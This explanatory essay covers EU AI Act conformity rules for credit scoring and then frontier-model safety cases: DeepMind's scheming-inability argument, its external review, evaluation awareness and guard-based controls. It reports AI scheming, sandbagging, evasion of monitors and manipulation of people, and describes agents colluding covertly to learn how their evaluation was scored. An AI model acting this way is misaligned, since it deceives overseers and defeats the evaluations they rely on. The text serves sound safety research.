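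The company would normally meet Article 15 with test results, but a proof could help. A scoring network with a few dozen inputs is probably small enough for today's verifiers, so the company might be able to prove that a higher income never lowers anyone's score. Article 15 neither requires nor rules out such evidence.

### What goes into the file

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures. These must state, among other things, which tests and validation the provider will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. They show that the provider has a plan for testing the model, but the results have to come from elsewhere. A bank that builds its own scoring model can meet most of this duty by following the governance rules that already apply to banks.

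The test results belong in the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV lists. The file must describe the model's general logic, the main design choices, the data and the metrics, and include test logs and signed, dated test reports. Like Article 17, Annex IV imposes a paperwork duty, but a more useful one, because an inspector can see from the file what the tests found and who signed them off. The description of the model's logic explains its design, but not why a particular applicant was refused.

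The Act defines validation data using the machine-learning sense of "validation", so the file can contain a long chapter on validation even if nobody has checked whether the model meets the banks' needs.

Article 13 requires the company to give the banks instructions that describe the model's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, and explain how to interpret a score. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the model's outputs. These duties call for documentation and, to some extent, explanation. The information has to be correct, but the Act sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful. A company could supply attribution scores for each applicant, and a loan officer might misread them as showing what would change the decision.

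### Who checks the file

Before selling the model, the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Credit scoring is in point 5 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of that list assess themselves, without an outside body. Those points also cover uses in education, employment, policing and migration.

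DATUREX's *Annex VI* reproduces the full procedure, which has three steps. The company "verifies" that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the model meets the requirements. It then "verifies" that its development process and its plans for monitoring the model after sale are consistent with that documentation. It could finish all three steps without running the model again, because the testing happened earlier. "Verifies" here means that the company has compared its own records with the law. This use of the word is acceptable in quality management, but a customer who reads "verified under the EU AI Act" may well assume that an inspector checked the model.

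Providers of the biometric systems in point 1 of the list, which include face recognition, may choose between assessing themselves and using a notified body if they have fully applied the official standards. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Providers must use one if suitable standards do not exist or if they have applied only part of them. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's assessment procedure, which may also involve an outside body.

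A notified body also starts from the quality system and the file, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. But it can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. The main practical difference between the two routes is that on this one, somebody who does not profit from the sale may run the model.

The Commission can move credit scoring and the other self-assessed uses to the stricter route. In doing so, it would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. A shortage of notified bodies is a reasonable argument for starting with self-assessment, since requiring outside checks achieves little if nobody is available to make them, but it is a weaker argument for keeping self-assessment permanently.

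The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the model. Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are exempt if the company set them out in advance and documented them. A company that describes its retraining plan in the original file might therefore retrain the model for years under one assessment. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software update, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this exemption.

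### What the CE mark means

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. By adding the mark, the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements and takes responsibility for that statement. The mark does not mean that a regulator has examined the model, that the model has reached any particular accuracy, or that its decisions are fair.

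Buyers can tell from the CE mark whether a notified body took part in the assessment. If one did, its identification number follows the letters. The mark on a self-assessed credit-scoring model, for example, will have no number.

The company must also enter the model in a public EU database, with its declaration and its instructions for use. Anyone will then be able to look up the accuracy the company claims. The test reports behind the claim stay in the technical file, which authorities can inspect but the public cannot.

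### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Words such as "appropriate" need to be made specific, and the EU has left most of that work to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system of a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Authorities can still find that the system breaks the law, but they need evidence to rebut the presumption.

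The European Commission, in its published answers to common questions about the Act, calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". A provider that doesn't follow a standard has to argue that its test results amount to an appropriate level of accuracy, while one that does has to show that it followed the standard, and the law then presumes that the accuracy is appropriate. If the standard mainly prescribes procedures, evidence that the provider followed them will be accepted in place of evidence about how well the model works.

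The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. Work was still under way in mid-2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That article says the standards are meant to help companies turn legal requirements into processes and workflows. This suggests that they will mostly cover how to choose, measure and record a threshold, and leave the number to the company. A general standard could hardly set one error rate for loans, exams and border checks. Even if a draft did contain a figure, meeting it would create no presumption of conformity until the Commission had cited the finished standard.

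The delay affects providers unequally. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start only when standards and other support were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. If there are no standards by then and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, a face-recognition company will have to go to a notified body, while the credit-scoring company will still assess itself, but with less guidance on what to assess.

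### The applicant's right to an explanation

The duties described so far protect a refused applicant only indirectly, but Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation. She can ask the bank for one if it based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the bank must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

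The Act does not say how detailed the explanation must be. A bank might tell an applicant that the model scored her 540 and that the bank refuses anyone below 600. This would accurately describe the bank's decision, but she could not use it to find a mistake in her score. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively, which the bank's reply would not do.

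EU data-protection law already gives people a similar right, which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile-phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information indicating that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

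The firm argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

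In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, without adopting this list as a minimum, that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and it had to let her understand which of her personal data the firm had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of its system did not excuse the firm from giving this explanation.

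The phrase "actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation the firm used. An account of some other calculation would not meet this requirement, however well CK understood it. If the real profile differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm had to explain the difference.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this explanation by rerunning the model with changed data, and an inspector can check it the same way. As with the dosing network, changing one input at a time may not be enough. If an applicant's income and time at her address were each enough for a refusal, she would learn the reasons only if the company changed both together.

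Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The ruling therefore bars a general rule in Austrian law that denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. It also lets the authority or court check whether the explanation matches the calculation, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

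The two rights overlap but cover different decisions. The data-protection right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The firm that calculates the score may then have to provide the explanation. Article 86 also covers cases in which a loan officer makes a real decision with the model's help, and it requires the bank to give the explanation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so its practical effect will probably be limited, according to an opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc.

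### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the postponement, citing delays in standards and national preparations. It also added the last date in the table. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the new dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions, and duties on staff's AI literacy |
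| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
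| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the credit-scoring company has no duty under the Act to carry out the testing, documentation or conformity assessment described here. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43, on conformity assessment, and Article 48, on the CE mark, are in a different section and are in force. But nobody has to use the procedure yet, because the Omnibus postponed Article 16, which requires providers to go through the assessment and add the mark.

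It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's social ministry gave consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). However, the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could cite that gap to refuse a request for an explanation today, and a court might have to decide whether the bank was right. Until then, an applicant refused credit can rely more safely on the data-protection right, which the Court of Justice has already interpreted.

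Some models may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. A company that lawfully puts a model on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it after that date without a conformity assessment, unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change, though lenders may need to retrain their models as the economy shifts.

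### The case for and against open wording

The Commission argues that the Act needs no figures because its requirements are "result-oriented" and leave technical solutions to standards that can adapt to new uses and technologies. The credit example supports this, since a legal minimum of 95% accuracy would have allowed the model that approves everybody and ruled out the useful one. The Commission also warns that 99% accuracy can be too low when a mistake makes an innocent person a suspect. If a face-recognition system wrongly matched 0.1% of the people at a station with 100,000 passengers a day, it would flag 100 innocent people every day.

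This is a good argument against writing a number into the law, but it doesn't justify the arrangement for credit scoring, where the seller chooses the number and nobody outside the company reviews the choice.

Open wording also makes it easier to mistake compliance for proof of safety. The Commission says the assessment lets providers demonstrate that they meet "the mandatory requirements for trustworthy AI", so a buyer could easily conclude that a compliant model is trustworthy. *Article 15*, a guide to demonstrating compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no checks on whether a provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates and completed robustness test reports. A model that misjudged a third of applicants could pass both checks if the documents recorded its failures. The Act also requires the accuracy to be appropriate, which no yes-or-no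 check on documents can establish.

A bank that wants to settle it needs to know which thresholds the company set, when it set them, and what the tests found. The Act entitles the bank to the instructions for use, which include the declared accuracy, but not to the test reports, so the bank would have to ask for those in its contract.

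## Safety cases for frontier models

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a credit-scoring model has to keep its test results on file but does not have to persuade any outsider that they show the model is safe to use. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have begun to write such an argument, called a safety case. Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit one in May 2025. Other researchers have since reviewed it in detail and tried to reuse it, with discouraging results.

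### A claim about what a model cannot do

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind presented a safety case about scheming, mainly for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has no such aims. Their top claim is therefore that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such aims, because it would lack the necessary abilities.

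The argument has this form:

severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness;

the model lacks stealth, or it lacks situational awareness;

therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

Stealth here means that a model hides its actions from overseers as effectively as the most skilled people could. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about its own training, deployment and oversight, uses them to pursue its goals, and looks for more.

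Phuong and colleagues supported the premise that severe harm requires stealth by comparing the model with an employee. They argued that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill. They supported the premise about awareness by citing other researchers' views.

The evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities came from tests. Five measured stealth: whether the model could cover its tracks, evade a monitor that reads its output, tell when someone was checking its work, break rules strategically over a long task, and steer a person towards a bad decision. Eleven measured situational awareness, mostly whether the model noticed that it could finish a task only by changing a setting in its own environment.

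The argument that a model lacks stealth or lacks awareness still holds if the developer is wrong about one ability, but how much this helps depends on whether errors about the two are independent. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the model lacks each ability. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both is only 1%. But a model that deliberately underperformed would do badly on both sets of tests for the same reason, so the chance could be close to 10%.

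Phuong and colleagues listed many weaknesses in their own safety case. A model might write code too sophisticated for people to review, or act before they could respond. A company might supervise its AI less closely than its staff to save money. The tests might be too narrow, and the human scores used for comparison came from very few people. The researchers still expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

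### What the reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who worked about one day a week for three months and had only limited contact with DeepMind. They praised the safety case's clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, then tried to show that the system was unsafe, a standard way to counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases.

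The reviewers first struggled to establish what the claim was about. Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and controlling software that let it act as an agent. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear to the reviewers whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release, although Gemini's model card cites it.

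Whether the safety argument works depends partly on where the model is used. The tests mainly examined the model on its own, but a company's working environment can make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, an employee who pastes internal security documents into a prompt gives the model facts that it failed to discover in the tests. A model that cannot act stealthily could still do harm if nobody monitored it.

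The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

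The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so they do not show that a schemer could succeed. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But CrowdStrike's update passed the company's ordinary controls, and a deliberate change that looked equally harmless might have passed too. This seriously weakens a premise that rests on an analogy with supervised employees.

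| DeepMind's claim | Support offered | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | Comparison with supervised employees | An intuitive analogy, without the threat modelling promised |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Published views of other researchers | Shows that awareness matters, but not how much is dangerous |
| The model lacks that stealth | Five tests | Moderate support on the tests themselves, weak support in deployment |
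| The model lacks that awareness | Eleven tests | Moderate support on the tests themselves, weak support in deployment |

The tests provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured variations of one skill, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim and two counted weakly against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being noticed.

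The reviewers hold that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion independent trials without a failure. No frontier developer could meet that standard today, and the reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field. The standard is harsh for a research paper but fair for a claim that uses the words "could not". The abstract's wording, "almost certainly incapable", is easier to defend.

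### Reusing the case at a robot maker

Companies that build aircraft or trains often buy a component together with its safety case and use that case as part of their own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this with DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

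The DeepMind safety case did not transfer to RobotCorp. RobotCorp's limit for unacceptable harm was a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The DeepMind case ruled out only billion-dollar disasters, so it gave almost no assurance about smaller harms, such as a robot arm breaking somebody's wrist. It also relied on Google's internal oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model. Nobody had resolved the doubts that Phuong and colleagues and the reviewers had raised.

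Because the argument depended on oversight, Barrett and colleagues questioned whether it had ever been an inability argument. A true inability argument would hold at any customer's site, regardless of the oversight there. If a model is harmless only because people are watching it, the developer is making a control argument, which claims that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm.

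The team then changed the question. RobotCorp would no longer decide whether to deploy the agent, only whether to pay for controls that might justify deploying it later. The new case sets a target: the probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months must be below 1 in 10,000. The team allowed half of this for harm from human malice and split the other half equally between scheming and mistakes:

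1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The team acknowledged that the target was not derived from anything. Observation could hardly confirm it, since the rule of three would require 30,000 separate three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years. The safety case therefore has to rely on the controls.

Some of those controls are physical. The robot has hard limits on its output that the agent's code cannot override, the agent cannot change safety settings, and a separate monitor can respond when something goes wrong. Other controls apply to the code before it reaches a robot. A gate blocks any change that does not match an approved request. Several different tools inspect the code in an environment the agent cannot alter, and one checks for changes that seem harmless separately but are harmful together. Two people review safety-related changes without first seeing the agent's explanation,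 which might sway them.

This plan is much more convincing than the inherited case, but the team marked the evidence for the new code controls "to be gathered" and admitted that the inspection tools might all miss the same faults. It kept the inability argument as a third layer but expected to remove it from the next version.

### Why inability arguments expire

The hospital's dosing network cannot send an email because it is designed to output only a number. This will remain true until somebody connects the network to something else. DeepMind claimed a different kind of inability for Gemini, which could write text and run programs but had failed certain tests of what it could do with them. A better model might pass the same tests.

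The reviewers point out that customers want most of the abilities that make scheming possible, and developers are working to build models that have them. An agent that understands its situation needs fewer instructions, and one that can plan around obstacles and predict what people will think is more useful for almost any office job. Phuong and colleagues' four-month limit was a sensible response, but they specified no measurable result that would end the safety case early.

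DeepMind's model card describes an alert threshold meant to cover the time between tests. If a model stays below it, DeepMind assumes that any model developed before the next scheduled tests will stay below the dangerous level. This works only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is larger than any improvement between rounds of tests. New software around an existing model can close part of that gap without any training. A test of stealth can also stop working without anyone noticing, because a model that became good enough at stealth could hide its ability from the test.

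By August 2026, some inability claims were becoming hard to make. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety framework. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Barrett and colleagues cite this incident as a display of stealth and situational awareness. They conclude that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable models.

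The alternatives are harder to support. A control argument needs evidence about every safeguard, and each customer has different safeguards. An argument that the model is aligned, and so would not cause harm in any setting, would suit customers best, but Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that has supplied one.

### A model that can tell it is being tested

All of these arguments need some evidence from tests, and tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in use. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during tests.

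In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to judge how likely each was to be an evaluation. The score measures how well a model ranks tests above real use, and guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's safety case, scored highest among the models at 0.83, while people scored 0.92. This makes a claim that the model lacks "basic" situational awareness seem less secure, though it does not contradict DeepMind's result, because recognising a test when asked is easier than using that knowledge to pursue an aim.

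How much this matters depends on how many tests a model recognises. Let h be the share of tests it recognises, m the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests, and r how often it misbehaves when it thinks a task is real. If it always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, then

failure rate in tests = r(1 − h)

failure rate in use = r(1 − m).

A score of 0.83 does not determine how many tests a model recognises or how many real tasks it mistakes for tests. But if its ratings for tests and for real tasks form bell curves of equal width, a model that mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests would recognise about 38% of tests. If it misbehaved in 1% of the tasks it thought were real, and never in those it thought were tests, it would misbehave in 0.62% of tests and 0.95% of real tasks. The tests would understate the problem by about a third, which a cautious developer could allow for.

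If the model recognised 99% of tests instead, it would misbehave in only 0.01% of them, and the rate in use would be 95 times as high. If 3,000 tests produced no failures, only about 30 of them would provide evidence about real use, and the developer could not tell which. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on r of about 10%, not 0.1%.

These figures assume that the model changes its behaviour when it detects a test, which Needham and colleagues' score does not show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on six models with public weights. In each model, a probe at the best layer distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. A probe alone cannot show that a model uses this information, but the study also examined the information's causal effect on what the models generate.

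Models also recognise tests without being asked to. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which Claude 3 Opus, during an information-retrieval task, reasoned that it was probably being tested, and other work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood exactly what an alignment test was for. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

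This is a particular problem for an inability argument. The developer wants to show that the model lacks situational awareness, but a model with enough of it could recognise the test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers of the DeepMind case complained that it offered no argument to rule this out. Nobody can currently prove that a model is not sandbagging, but a developer could make the tests resemble real work more closely, or train a copy of the model specifically to pass them and see how much its scores rise.

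### Safety cases without safety engineering

Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the more basic objection, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the work that makes one valuable. Developers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in aviation and nuclear power, but that record is no reason to expect them to work for AI unless developers also adopt those industries' methods.

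In safety-critical industries such as aviation, engineers start a safety case when they start the design. They list the hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and record who accepted the risk that remains. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and a test with a bird or a block of ice checks only some of those decisions. Feakins and colleagues found that most work on frontier safety cases begins once the model is finished, and argues that the model is safe to release because tests have not found anything dangerous. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument connecting the results to the claim.

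The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can calculate how thick a blade must be to make it stronger. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it, so they cannot trace its behaviour back to design decisions in the same way. Feakins and colleagues are still right that developers make many decisions earlier, such as which data to leave out, whether to train a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to read, and who may stop the project.

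They warn that a safety case can otherwise become "paper safety", a document that justifies what its writers already intended to do. A well-known British example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had recently been completed. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm this, and many hazards were still unresolved when they finished.

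Phuong and colleagues did better than the Nimrod's engineers in one respect, because they published their doubts. But they neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable, and a hurried reader might remember only "could not cause severe harm". A frontier developer also has more reason than the Nimrod's engineers to want to conclude that its product is safe, because a rival may soon release a model.

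Using AI to write safety cases could make the paperwork problem worse. Barrett and colleagues warn that generated documents can look coherent even if nobody in the company understands the argument. They suggest asking whoever approves a system to explain its safety case without AI help, predict what would follow if one piece of evidence were wrong, and find a flaw planted in a plausible document. They designed such tests for RobotCorp but did not run them.

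### Why developers write them anyway

Without a safety case, a company can still decide whether to release its model, but it doesn't have to explain the decision. Lee and colleagues defend safety cases partly because they require a developer to state a claim, name the system it is comparing the model with, and show which evidence supports which step. The reviewers could object to DeepMind's analogy with employees, the most doubtful premise in its argument, because Phuong and colleagues had written it down. If DeepMind had published only the test scores, the reviewers would not have seen that premise.

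Another reason for safety cases is that no simple measure can replace an argument. Waymo can compare its safety case with a record of crashes over millions of miles, but a frontier developer wants to prevent disasters that have never happened, so it has to combine test results, monitoring and security measures into one judgement. Google DeepMind and Anthropic included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has researched them since 2024.

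Ryan Greenblatt, whose view Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. The Nimrod safety case supports his worry. But someone has to interpret the evidence, and an outsider can correct a written argument more easily than an unwritten one.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, because the safety argument would be made during training rather than at release.

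In November, OpenAI adopted safety cases as part of its process. Under the policy in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

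The 35-second limit is a claim that a safety case can support well. An engineer can give the order hundreds of times under different loads and measure the delay, and the result does not depend on the model's goals or on whether it can detect the test. The limit helps only if somebody notices the problem and gives the order. OpenAI will face the same difficulties as DeepMind with harder claims, such as how a model will behave once staff are using it. Outsiders can judge how well OpenAI handles these difficulties only if it publishes its safety cases, or at least lets independent reviewers read them.

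### Simpler checks around the model

The hospital can enforce its dose limit without proving anything about its network by putting a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the nurse. If the patient weighs 50 kilograms or less and the recommended dose is above 40 milligrams, the code withholds the recommendation and calls the pharmacist. An engineer can verify those lines in an afternoon, and they will work just as well after the hospital retrains the network or replaces it with a much larger one.

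Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this approach for AI in general. They think that testing alone can justify only everyday levels of confidence, that nobody understands large learned systems well enough to justify more, and that proposals for guaranteed safe AI are speculative. They would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, or guards, that check its behaviour while it runs. Further guards can check those guards, ending with conventional components that engineers know how to assure. Bloomfield also worked on the DeepMind review and the RobotCorp study, so those projects are not independent support for the idea.

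Most of the evidence in the safety case must then be about the guard rather than the model. If the guard stops every dose over the limit, the hospital needs to know how often the network recommends one only to estimate how often the pharmacist will be called. Evaluation awareness matters much less too, because the guard applies the same rule in tests and in use.

A guard works when engineers can define the forbidden condition by something the guard can measure reliably, and when there is a safe way to respond. Withholding a dose for ten minutes or stopping a train is usually safe. An aircraft's controls can't safely be switched off in flight, so a guard there needs a simpler backup system that can keep the aircraft flying.

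| System | What a simple guard can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing network | The dose is within the limit for the recorded weight | The dose suits this patient |
| Factory robot | Speed and force stay within fixed limits | The robot is assembling the right part for a reason its owner would accept |
| Coding agent | Each change matches an approved request | An approved change contains no subtle sabotage |
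| Email assistant | The recipient is on an approved list | The message is honest and gives good advice |

The conditions in the last column have no agreed formula, so a simple program cannot enforce them. Sometimes it can enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, a company that cannot define a harmful email can block its assistant from writing to anyone outside the company, though this makes the assistant much less useful. A chatbot meant to advise the public would not be useful under any comparable restriction.

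Perception is as much of a problem for guards as for proofs about driverless cars, because a guard must detect a pedestrian to protect one, and usually needs machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will contain AI. To limit the trust this requires, they suggest using several different sensors and methods, and dividing the conditions of use into small, well-defined situations that engineers can assess separately.

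Safeguards also need protection from the system they monitor. RobotCorp's safety case assumes an opponent that codes as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread a harmful change over many small ones. Against that opponent, a physical limit on the robot's force is much more dependable than another code inspection. The case also doesn't count an inspection tool as an independent check if the agent helped write it, since the tool might miss the same flaws as the agent. That rule will be hard to follow as AI writes more of every company's software, including the software that monitors AI.

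Where no simple guard is possible, a developer can have a second model judge the first one's work, but the two may miss the same things, especially if they learned from similar data. Bloomfield and Rushby's remaining strategy is resilience, which means accepting that some failures will happen and preparing to recover from them, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup or withdrawing a faulty release. They do not recommend relying on resilience for irreversible harm, the kind that DeepMind's case was supposed to rule out.
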